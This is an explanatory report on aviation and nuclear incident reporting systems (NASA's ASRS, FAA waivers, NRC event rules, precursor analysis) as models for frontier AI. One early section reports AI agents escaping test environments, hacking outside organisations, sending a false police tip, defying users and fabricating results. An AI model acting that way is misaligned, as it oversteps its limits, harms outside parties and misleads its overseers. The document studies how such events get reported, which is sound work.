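# Aviation and nuclear incident reporting as models for frontier AI

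## What is incident reporting, and why do people look to aviation and nuclear power?

Incident reporting means telling a responsible body about events that caused harm, or could have, so that others can prevent similar events or hold someone to account. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals, railways and chemical works do it. In the United States, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA and gain some relief from punishment. A nuclear plant must notify its regulator of certain events within hours. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed similar systems for artificial intelligence for several years, and the proposals became urgent in 2026, when AI systems under test broke into outside organisations' computers.

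### Accidents, incidents, near misses and precursors

Suppose an airliner taxiing in fog takes a wrong turn onto a runway as another aircraft comes in to land. The landing crew see it and climb away, and nobody is hurt. This is a near miss, an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. If the aircraft had collided and killed someone, it would have been an accident, an event that causes serious harm or damage. The wrong turn is a precursor, an event on a known path to a severe accident, and would be one even if the runway had been empty. "Incident" is the broadest term and covers any event that caused harm or could have.

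Each law defines an incident in its own way. Under *§ 830.2 Definitions* in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), an aircraft accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage between the time anyone boards to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety, so US aviation law does not count accidents as incidents. If a passenger breaks an arm in turbulence, the event is an accident, but a simple finger fracture would not make it one. If the two aircraft on the foggy runway had only clipped wingtips and nobody had been seriously hurt, the event would count as an incident, because wingtip damage is not "substantial".

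British government guidance, *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), adds a middle category, the serious incident, for events with a high probability of an accident. Its first example is a near collision that requires an avoiding manoeuvre. *Reportable Incidents*, an entry in the aviation safety reference work SKYbrary, quotes the international standard, under which an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". The fog, the signs and the wrong turn, for example, would have been the same whether or not the landing crew looked up in time. Much of the case for reporting rests on this idea.

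"Precursor" is a looser word. Some specialists apply it only to the events immediately before an accident, while others include shifts in an organisation's culture or even events outside the organisation, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The academy asked its workshop participants to keep to "events in the accident chain". The narrow sense suits a reporting rule better because a regulator can list events more easily than changes in culture.

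AI has no settled vocabulary of this kind. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found that there was no consensus as of July 2025 on what an AI incident is. Their working definition includes near misses and events that caused harm, but excludes system flaws that have not yet led to an event.

### The choices in any reporting system

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine US industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found large differences in design.

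Incident reporting systems differ in who reports. It may be the person who made the mistake, a colleague, the company, the victim or a bystander, and they know different things. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer's estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

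It also matters who receives the reports, because a regulator can punish the person who reports. Pilots have been readier to trust the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because NASA, which runs it for the FAA, cannot punish them. Companies can also report to an industry body, as US nuclear operators do with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Members of the public mostly turn to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time.

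Reporting is mandatory when the law requires it for events that meet a stated threshold, and voluntary otherwise. Mandates usually cover serious harm, and voluntary channels cover much of the rest. The threshold is hard to set because a very low one overwhelms the recipient with reports and a vague one makes evasion easier. Wei and Heim retell a case from Pecht and colleagues in which US car-safety rules did not make clear which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified.

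Reports can be confidential or anonymous. The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but does not reveal the name, whereas even the recipient does not know who sent an anonymous report. Anonymity reduces the fear of reprisal, which Wei and Heim describe as a primary reason individuals stay silent, but it also makes follow-up questions difficult or impossible. Many systems therefore take confidential reports and de-identify them before passing them on, removing anything that would show who sent the report or whom it concerns.

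A reporter may want protection from penalties and liability as well as secrecy. Under non-punitive reporting, the authority promises not to punish honest mistakes that people disclose through the system. A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a reporter from some penalties or liability if the reporter meets stated conditions. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that companies, like individuals, worry that their reports will be used against them. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details can help prevent a repeat, but they are equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

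Finally, the recipient has to act on the report, for example by sharing it with other companies, publishing it, ordering an audit or taking enforcement action. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI companies, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond. The Forum uses "incident reporting" more narrowly than most, to mean formal notices to a government body about events that meet set criteria. It would leave most near misses to voluntary information sharing, so its own members would have no legal duty to report them.

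These choices tend to go together because some systems exist for learning and others for accountability. Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both purposes, since people will not voluntarily report their errors to an agency that may fine them for those errors. They suggest building a separate system for each purpose.

### Why the question became pressing for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to take actions by itself to pursue a goal, for example by browsing the web or running code. An agent typically consists of at least one model and the software that gives the model its tools, according to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies for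 technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA).

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, soon came to light (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). By August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a list of 44 cases in which leading companies' agents had defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

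Companies were often slow to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Some delays arose because companies detected incidents late. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Hoefer reports that Anthropic did not detect this until late September.

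Demands for a legal duty to report incidents followed quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was among the first lawmakers to respond to the breach by calling for stronger federal regulation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted companies to be required to disclose their agents' attacks, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. In October a new White House task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and the three agencies' guidance set out channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the government. But the guidance is voluntary, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required a company to report an agent's escape.

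### The argument from analogy

People with different interests cite the same precedents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a research paper, notes that reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry gather extensive data on accidents and near misses. The Frontier Model Forum cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have faced similar problems. The comparison rests on four premises.

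1. Severe accidents are rare, so a field that learns only from them learns slowly and at great cost.
2. Severe accidents share causes with lesser events, which happen far more often.
3. The people who see those lesser events first have reasons to hide them.
4. When reports of lesser events reach others, they can fix the cause before it produces an accident.

If all four hold, a field where people fear severe accidents should make it either safe or compulsory for insiders to report less serious events, and then share the lessons.

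Evidence from the older industries is stronger for the claim that minor events are far more common than serious ones than for the claim that both have the same causes. The difference in frequency is well documented. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Shojania and colleagues estimate that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. These counts cannot show that the causes are the same. For that, Wei and Heim rely on work by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke, who linked a fall in near misses to a fall in harmful events. Chemical companies act as if the causes are shared. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) drew on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites to show how firms can find weak points in their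 near-miss programmes, but such interviews describe good practice and do not test whether near misses and harmful events share causes.

Any of the four premises could fail for AI. Frontier AI has had no disaster on the scale of a reactor meltdown, so there is no record of severe accidents to compare lesser events with. Some of its harms may also be common and thinly spread instead of rare and severe. Lesser events may not share causes with severe ones either. An agent that cheats in a test may or may not be showing an early form of something dangerous, and Hoefer expects that a body of reports would reveal some behaviour that looks alarming in tests but seldom leads towards harm.

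Insiders also may not see the trouble first. Hugging Face detected the July attack on its own systems, and Anthropic overlooked its model's message to the police for about two months. Some dangerous uses involve no frontier developer. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. An airline can fix a fault by replacing the part across its fleet, but Wei and Heim observe that safety failures in AI models are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. AI developers also compete fiercely and may not want to tell their rivals what went wrong.

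Arnold and Llerena give a reason for mandatory reporting that depends much less on these premises. Companies know far more about their models than governments do, and compulsory reports of serious events would narrow the gap. That would be useful even if other developers learned nothing from the reports.

### Several aviation models and several nuclear ones

"The aviation model" can refer to ASRS, which takes voluntary, confidential reports from individuals; to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and has no regulatory authority; or to the rules that require airlines to report certain accidents and collisions. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and it runs some of them jointly with labour unions. Nuclear power plants send compulsory event reports to the regulator and also exchange lessons through INPO. The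 International Atomic Energy Agency has separate international reporting systems for power plants, fuel cycle facilities and research reactors.

Advocates of AI incident reporting draw on different parts of these systems. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a voluntary reporting hub for AI, inspired partly by ASRS. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, along with an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena, in a passage that Common Dreams quoted in September 2026, had in mind crash investigators, who have legal authority to compel evidence. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the same month, combines mandatory reports of near misses, independent investigation of the serious ones, and trials of a safe harbour for companies that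 come forward early.

An objection to one of these models may not apply to another. If rival companies will not volunteer their mistakes, for example, a copy of ASRS for AI developers would receive few reports, but an investigator with the power to demand records could still examine any incident it learned of.

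## How does NASA's reporting system get pilots to admit mistakes?

Pilots report their own mistakes to ASRS because NASA keeps their names from the FAA, and because the FAA usually waives the penalty for an honest mistake if the pilot filed a report. The two agencies adopted this arrangement after a fatal crash and a first attempt that pilots would not use.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington diverted to Dulles airport because of high crosswinds at Washington National. The controller cleared the crew for an approach to runway 12 while still 44 miles out, and gave them no minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude printed on the side view of his approach chart. He noticed that the overhead view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby route, but decided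 it did not apply because he was not on that route. The aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They landed safely and discovered the error only when they reviewed the chart on the ground. That January, their company had started a programme that let pilots report incidents without fear of punishment, so the crew reported the error. The company warned its other pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) does not name the airline, but NASA has since identified it as United.

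ASRS's founders concluded that airlines had no way to pass such warnings to one another. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the system's newsletter, still gives that account. But according to the investigators, a representative of the other airline did contact the FAA's tower at Dulles, and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. The airline then saw no need to recommend that the FAA change anything.

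The FAA had heard about the wider problem years earlier. The US Air Force questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself warned the agency in writing that the confusion over clearances was potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it less than six months later. Connell, a former director of ASRS, told AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, that United had also raised the matter and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". A better channel between airlines might have saved Flight 514, but the FAA might also have prevented the crash by acting on the warnings it already had.

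Witnesses at the investigators' public hearing said pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked the FAA to set up a reporting system with immunity. In April 1975 the FAA announced the Aviation Safety Reporting Program. Pilots and controllers who promptly reported a violation would not be disciplined unless the case involved recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, a crime or an accident, according to an agency chronology reposted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). The FAA had run immunity programmes before, but only for near collisions in the air.

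By Connell's account, the FAA received no reports for six months. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, told the FAA that it could not collect the reports itself and pressed for NASA to collect them instead. NASA took over on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of the results.

The FAA had already offered immunity in 1975, so the most likely reason for the difference is that reports now went to NASA instead of the FAA. Other factors may also have contributed. NASA redesigned the programme, and representatives of pilots and other aviation workers helped shape it and then promoted it to their unions. Some pilots may also have been waiting for the new system to open, since the FAA and NASA had signed their agreement in August 1975.

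### What happens to a report

Suppose a private pilot flies through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport without permission. No other aircraft has to turn away, but she has probably broken a rule, and a controller may have seen her on radar. That evening she fills in NASA's online form, explaining that she had stopped checking the map while she reprogrammed her navigation unit.

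The top of the form, called the identification strip, has the pilot's name and contact details. NASA stamps it with the date and time of receipt. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA does not let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

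At this stage the analysts sort the reports. NASA sends reports about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, both with the reporter's name included. The analysts also pull out any report that points to an urgent hazard. Our pilot's report fits none of these categories, so it waits for a decision on whether to analyse it further.

If the analysts choose the pilot's report, one of them may phone her to ask, for example, whether the boundary was hard to make out on her chart. They are not allowed to call the controller to check her story. Reynard, then director of ASRS, explained in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the system's mandate forbids analysts to verify or refute a report by contacting other people. If the controller has also filed a report, the analysts combine the two into one record.

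NASA then sends the strip back to the pilot as proof that she filed, and keeps no copy. The analysts also remove the names of other people, companies and aircraft, and NASA destroys the original. Her report was confidential when it arrived and is now anonymous, so NASA no longer has a name that anyone could demand or leak.

The pilot's account probably will not go into a public database. Fewer than 20% of reports do, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for its own copy of the data. NASA keeps only a broad category for each of the others.

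If several other pilots had strayed across the same corner, the analysts might suspect the chart and send an alert to whoever publishes it. NASA sends urgent warnings as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices, and it raises some of them in a monthly call with the FAA, but it cannot order a correction. In 2023 one notice concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another concerned two charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and an FAA office arranged to correct them.

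The pilot might also find her own story, without her name, in *CALLBACK*, the monthly newsletter ASRS has published since 1979. It prints extracts from reports so that other pilots can learn from them, and NASA counts more than 1.5 million reads a year.

### What the FAA waives and what it does not

The FAA makes two promises to people who file reports. It will not use their reports against them, which lawyers call use immunity. Under certain conditions, it will also spare them a penalty even if it can prove a violation from other evidence, which Reynard calls transactional immunity.

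The promise not to use reports is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25. It bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. The FAA can still investigate the event itself. If the controller reports our pilot, or radar data show where she flew, the agency can open a case without seeing what she told NASA. Air Facts Journal, a magazine for private pilots, points out that the FAA usually has other information of this kind when it investigates.

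The promise about penalties comes from Advisory Circular 00-46F, the current edition of the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The agency may still find that the pilot committed a violation. But it will neither fine her nor suspend her pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
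- No FAA enforcement action had found her in violation of the aviation rules in the five years before the event.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when she became aware of it or should have.

Our pilot meets the conditions for a waiver, so she shows the FAA her strip and keeps her certificate. The finding stays on her record, though, and she won't get a waiver if she strays again within five years. Only a finding uses up the waiver, so she can keep sending reports to NASA as often as she likes.

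The 10-day filing limit used to cause trouble because many pilots first learned of a problem when an FAA inspector called several weeks after the flight. AOPA says many FAA officials accepted reports filed promptly after such a call. The FAA wrote this practice into the 2011 edition of the circular.

The exclusion for accidents depends on the legal definition of an accident, not on how badly anyone behaved. The waiver can therefore cover a pilot who carelessly clips another aircraft's wingtip, but not a pilot whose passenger breaks an arm in turbulence, even if the pilot's mistake was small.

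The waiver has a weaker legal footing than the ban on using reports, because it rests on an advisory circular, which does not have the force of law. The FAA has already narrowed it once, in July 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters should have this protection at all. Reynard believed the change saved the system, because the FAA would eventually have abandoned the broader waiver and the reporting programme with it. He also thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without a ban on using the reports. American pilots have had some form of both protections since 1976, so nobody has tested this on them.

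### Why people use it

NASA cannot punish pilots, and the FAA's circular records no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over. Together, these protections remove the most obvious reason to stay silent, and they also seem to encourage candor. Reynard reported that human error appeared in more than 70% of the roughly 297,000 reports ASRS had received by then, and that most reporters were frank about their own part in it. He thought mandatory systems could produce more data but of poorer quality, because people who must report may do little more than fill in the blanks.

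The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report as well. Someone with no interest in safety research will still spend half an hour on a form that may protect her certificate. The drawback is that people who fear they have broken a rule have more to gain from filing than people who notice a faded runway sign. The FAA acknowledges that some reporters may file mainly to reduce their own culpability, but believes this is becoming less common as confidence in the system grows.

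People also need to see that NASA uses their reports. Reynard expected most of them to stop reporting if they heard nothing back. In his day, NASA returned each identification strip with a thank-you letter, the latest newsletter and two blank report forms, and analysts sometimes added a personal note.

Reporters are easier to hide because so many people can report. In February 2026 ASRS received 8,846 reports, of which 6,113 came from airline, air taxi and private pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants, 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics. Once analysts have removed the name and the airline, a story about a misheard altitude could have come from thousands of pilots, though colleagues might still recognise a very unusual event. Having many reports also makes patterns easier to find. Reynard's staff stopped trying to judge which reports were trivial, because some that looked unimportant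 alone turned out to share an underlying cause with others. An industry with only a few companies would find it harder to hide reporters and to find patterns.

### Reporting inside an airline

Many airline employees can also report through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which their company runs under an agreement with the union and the FAA. A committee with at least one member from each party reviews every report and votes on whether to accept it. If the members agree to accept it, the FAA generally takes no action over an apparent violation, and the committee usually works out a remedy, according to an article in Corporate Compliance Insights. If they reject it, the reporter may face enforcement.

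This arrangement shows that people will sometimes report to a body that includes the regulator. The FAA has a representative on the committee, but so do the union and the employer, and all three work within terms they have negotiated. The committee knows which airline and procedure a report concerns, so it can arrange retraining or have a manual rewritten, while NASA can only alert someone else. But reporters are less sure of protection than they are with NASA, because it depends on how the committee votes.

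*ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper from about 2002, describes other weaknesses of company programmes. Employees may not be fully open about their colleagues' mistakes or their own, and a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. Above all, what one company learns may never reach the others. United's 1974 programme, an early example, got an honest report from the crew who nearly hit the mountain, but the warning did not reach TWA.

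Most ASAP programmes were sharing their data with ASRS by the time of NASA's paper, and companies can now send copies of reports to NASA electronically. A single report from an airline pilot may therefore end up in both systems. Controllers have a similar but separate programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, and the penalty waiver in the FAA's circular does not apply to those it covers.

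### Why the number of reports says little about safety

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By 1997 it was receiving about 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a conference paper. NASA counted 106,087 in 2023, and by April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total. A rise or fall in reports does not mean that flying has become more dangerous or safer. In 2020, for example, reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft.

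Nobody knows what share of events people report to ASRS, so the number of events can't be calculated from the number of reports. A hundred reports could come from 1,000 events if people reported one in ten, or from 200 if they reported half. If reports double, there may be twice as many events, people may be twice as willing to report them, or the form may have become easier to send. Calculating a rate would also require the number of flights on which the event could have happened.

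The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs an ASAP for charter operators, faced this difficulty in 2025. Its monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, while regulatory violations fell from six to none. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the early figures, that safety had improved, or that fewer employees were taking part. AIN (2025), a trade publication, suggested that lower participation could be the more likely explanation because reporting to ASRS had stayed high. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* described the year's lower volume as an encouraging sign, but the foundation also planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue", which would also reduce the number of reports. Reports and events need separate counts too, since the foundation's 2,079 reports that year concerned only 1,458 events.

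Analysts choose which reports to enter in the public ASRS database, which adds a further layer of selection. If 30% of its records on a topic mentioned fatigue, that would not show that fatigue played a part in 30% of such events, or even in 30% of the reports NASA received on the topic.

NASA warns on its *ASRS Database Online* page that it does not verify reports, and even honest witnesses can be wrong. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ widely from the flight data recorder's figures.

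ASRS data also cannot provide an accident rate, because ASRS does not keep reports of accidents. To learn how often a given type of near miss ends in a crash, researchers must match ASRS reports with accident records from elsewhere. The FAA advises against using the data to work out distributions or trends in general, but considers them very effective for finding hazards and precursors that deserve a closer look. For example, a few independent reports of the same confusing chart justify checking it, no matter how many other pilots did not report a problem.

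### Has it prevented accidents?

There is good evidence that ASRS draws attention to hazards and that people respond. In its first quarter, NASA sent out 130 alert bulletins and received replies about 108 of them. By April 2026 it had issued more than 8,150 alerts of all kinds. A reply doesn't always mean the hazard was fixed, but some alerts have led to fixes, including the changes at Los Angeles and to the mismatched charts.

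The number of alerts has not kept pace with the number of reports. NASA issued one bletin for every 11 reports in that first quarter, and one alert for every 246 reports in February 2026. The comparison is rough because the types of alert have changed. Alerts may have become rarer relative to reports because many reports now describe familiar problems, airlines deal with more hazards themselves, or analysts have become more selective.

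NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule and the airborne system that warns pilots of a possible collision. The sterile cockpit rule bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight. These claims about ASRS's influence are plausible, but they come from the agency that runs it, and regulators, manufacturers and accident investigators also contributed to the reforms.

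NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented unknowable, and Reynard, who directed the system, wrote that it is impossible to document a non-event. He still thought it reasonable to say that ASRS had saved lives. He may well have been right, but this was his judgement and not the result of a controlled evaluation. Such an evaluation would be hard to design because ASRS opened to the whole country on the same day, leaving no comparable group of American pilots without it.

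Falling accident rates do not prove that ASRS has made flying safer. ACSF notes that US accidents have trended downward for 20 years even though flight hours have increased, but ASRS was already nearly 30 years old when that period began. Its earliest years are also hard to interpret, because the FAA made other changes after the crash of Flight 514. It ordered airlines to fit equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground, moved to add altitude warnings to controllers' radar, and amended its rules to stress that pilots must query an unclear clearance. If fewer airliners flew into mountains after 1976, any of these measures could be the reason. The effect of ASRS is even harder to isolate because it works only through changes that other people make. When a report leads to a better chart or a new cockpit rule, the reporting system and the change both contribute to any accident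 prevented.

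## What must nuclear plants report, and why do they also tell each other?

US nuclear plants must phone their federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), within one, four or eight hours of certain events, and must explain many of them in writing within 60 days. They also share lessons with one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Another plant had told the NRC about a very similar failure 18 months before the accident, but nobody clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

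### Phone calls first, then a written report

On the morning of the Three Mile Island accident, staff at the plant phoned the NRC's regional office and reached an answering service, because the office had not opened yet. In 1980 the NRC began requiring plants to report significant events immediately. Each plant reported mainly through a dedicated telephone line to an operations centre, where a duty officer was available 24 hours a day.

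The current rule is *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR). A companion rule, *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* (eCFR), covers the written reports. Between them they list several dozen triggers, including these:

| Deadline | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|
| One hour, by phone | The plant declares an emergency. Operators knowingly depart from a licence limit because safety requires it. |
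| Four hours, by phone | The crew begins a shutdown that the licence requires. The protection system shuts down a running reactor unexpectedly. The company plans a news release about an event that concerns public health. |
| Eight hours, by phone | The crew finds a main safety barrier seriously degraded. An emergency generator starts in response to a real need. A contaminated person goes to an outside hospital. |
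| 60 days, in writing | The crew completes a required shutdown. The plant has run in a condition that its licence prohibits. A single cause has disabled equipment in more than one safety system. |

In an emergency, the plant calls state or local authorities first and the NRC immediately afterwards. It does not have to diagnose the problem before calling. The rule requires the plant to keep the NRC informed as the event unfolds, including about "plant behavior that is not understood". The NRC can also ask the plant to keep the line open.

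The written report, called a Licensee Event Report, must be clear enough for an expert who has never seen the plant to understand. It gives the cause of each failure, if known, how staff discovered the problem, the maker and model of each part that failed, earlier similar events at the plant, and what the company will do to prevent more. If human error was a root cause, the report must discuss the circumstances. It also names someone the NRC can phone with questions.

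According to NRC training material, the two rules exist to help with emergency response and to feed operating experience back into how plants are run. The phone calls mostly serve the first purpose and the written reports the second.

This is almost the reverse of ASRS. The company reports instead of the individual, the report goes to the body that can punish the company, and the public can read it. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* lists these reports among the agency's public records. The rules offer no immunity, but under its enforcement policy the NRC treats companies more leniently when they find and fix their own violations. A company that fails to report commits a further violation. Many of the events would also be hard to hide. Grid operators notice within seconds when a large reactor stops without warning.

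### How a licence turns an oddity into a reportable fact

Much of the reporting system depends on a document in every plant's licence called the Technical Specifications. It sets out which equipment must work, how often staff must test it, and how long the reactor may run when something is broken.

Suppose a reactor has two emergency diesel generators to power the cooling pumps if the grid fails, and one of them fails a routine test. The Technical Specifications typically give the crew 72 hours to repair it. The crew need not call the NRC, because the rules generally exempt the failure of a single component with a working backup.

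By 8 a.m. on Thursday the generator is still out of order, so the crew starts to shut the reactor down. They now have four hours to phone the NRC. Once the shutdown is complete, the company must also submit a written report.

If the mechanics find that the generator broke three weeks before the test, the reactor has been running for longer than its licence allows with one working generator. The company must write a report even though nothing else went wrong. If the mechanics find the second generator broken too, the plant may have lost the ability to cope with an accident, and the crew must call within eight hours, or sooner if they have to begin a shutdown.

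The crew compares the state of the plant with written limits that the company and the NRC agreed on years before, when neither had anything to hide, so nobody has to decide whether the event was alarming. An inspector can make the same comparison later to check whether the company should have reported the event.

Other triggers are more open to interpretation. For example, a plant must report a condition that "significantly degrades plant safety", and engineers can disagree about what is significant. NRC guidance therefore discusses each trigger separately.

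The triggers can also produce too many reports. The NRC's *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) changed both rules to cut reports about events of little or no safety significance. It also extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60.

### Has the overhaul of 2025 changed these rules?

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, has not yet changed what nuclear plants must report, but it probably will. It called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* gives the deadlines as nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them.

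In August 2018 the nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to stop requiring phone calls about any events that are not emergencies, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). The institute argued that the calls duplicated what plants already told the NRC's on-site inspectors. In 2021 the NRC agreed to consider the issue, and its staff later described a planned rule that would eliminate some of the calls and let plants notify the agency in other ways.

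The subject came up again in September 2026, in a large package of proposed changes for existing and new reactors. The package would update the requirements for reporting nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping, according to Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule, about four months after the executive order's deadline.

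The overhaul's first rules concern licensing, not reporting. One lets companies reuse test data from government reactor projects when they apply for a licence (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). Another speeds up hearings on disputed licences (the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*). A separate licensing framework for newer designs, published in March 2026, has its own immediate-notification rule (eCFR's *§ 53.1630*).

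If the NRC stops requiring a phone call but still requires the written report, other plants will still be able to learn from the record, but the NRC will lose the chance to ask questions during the event.

### How near was the miss?

Event reports show that something went wrong but not how close the plant came to disaster. Since 1979 the NRC has tried to measure this through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts review event reports and inspection findings, choose the more serious ones, and estimate how likely each was to lead to reactor core damage.

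They do this with a risk model of the plant, which maps the combinations of failures that could lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability. The analysts mark whatever failed in the real event as failed and leave everything else at its usual probability. The result is the conditional core damage probability:

P(core damage | what actually happened)

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a storm cuts a plant off from the grid, and one of its two diesel generators does not start. The other does, so the pumps keep running and nobody is hurt. If a generator in working order fails 1 time in 50, and the crew has a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time after losing both, the probability of core damage was 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. If both generators had been in working order when the storm arrived, and their failures were independent, it would have been 1/50 × 1/50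 × 1/20, or 1 in 50,000. The two events would have looked much the same to the plant's neighbours, but core damage was 50 times as likely in the first. Real models contain thousands of combinations and allow for faults that disable both generators at once.

Some faults sit unnoticed for months without setting off an event. For these the analysts estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

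increase = P(core damage with the fault) − P(core damage without it)

An event or fault counts as a precursor if the figure is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

The best-known significant precursor of recent decades was found in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when they discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the lid. Boric acid, which plants add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, which is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure when the reactor is running.

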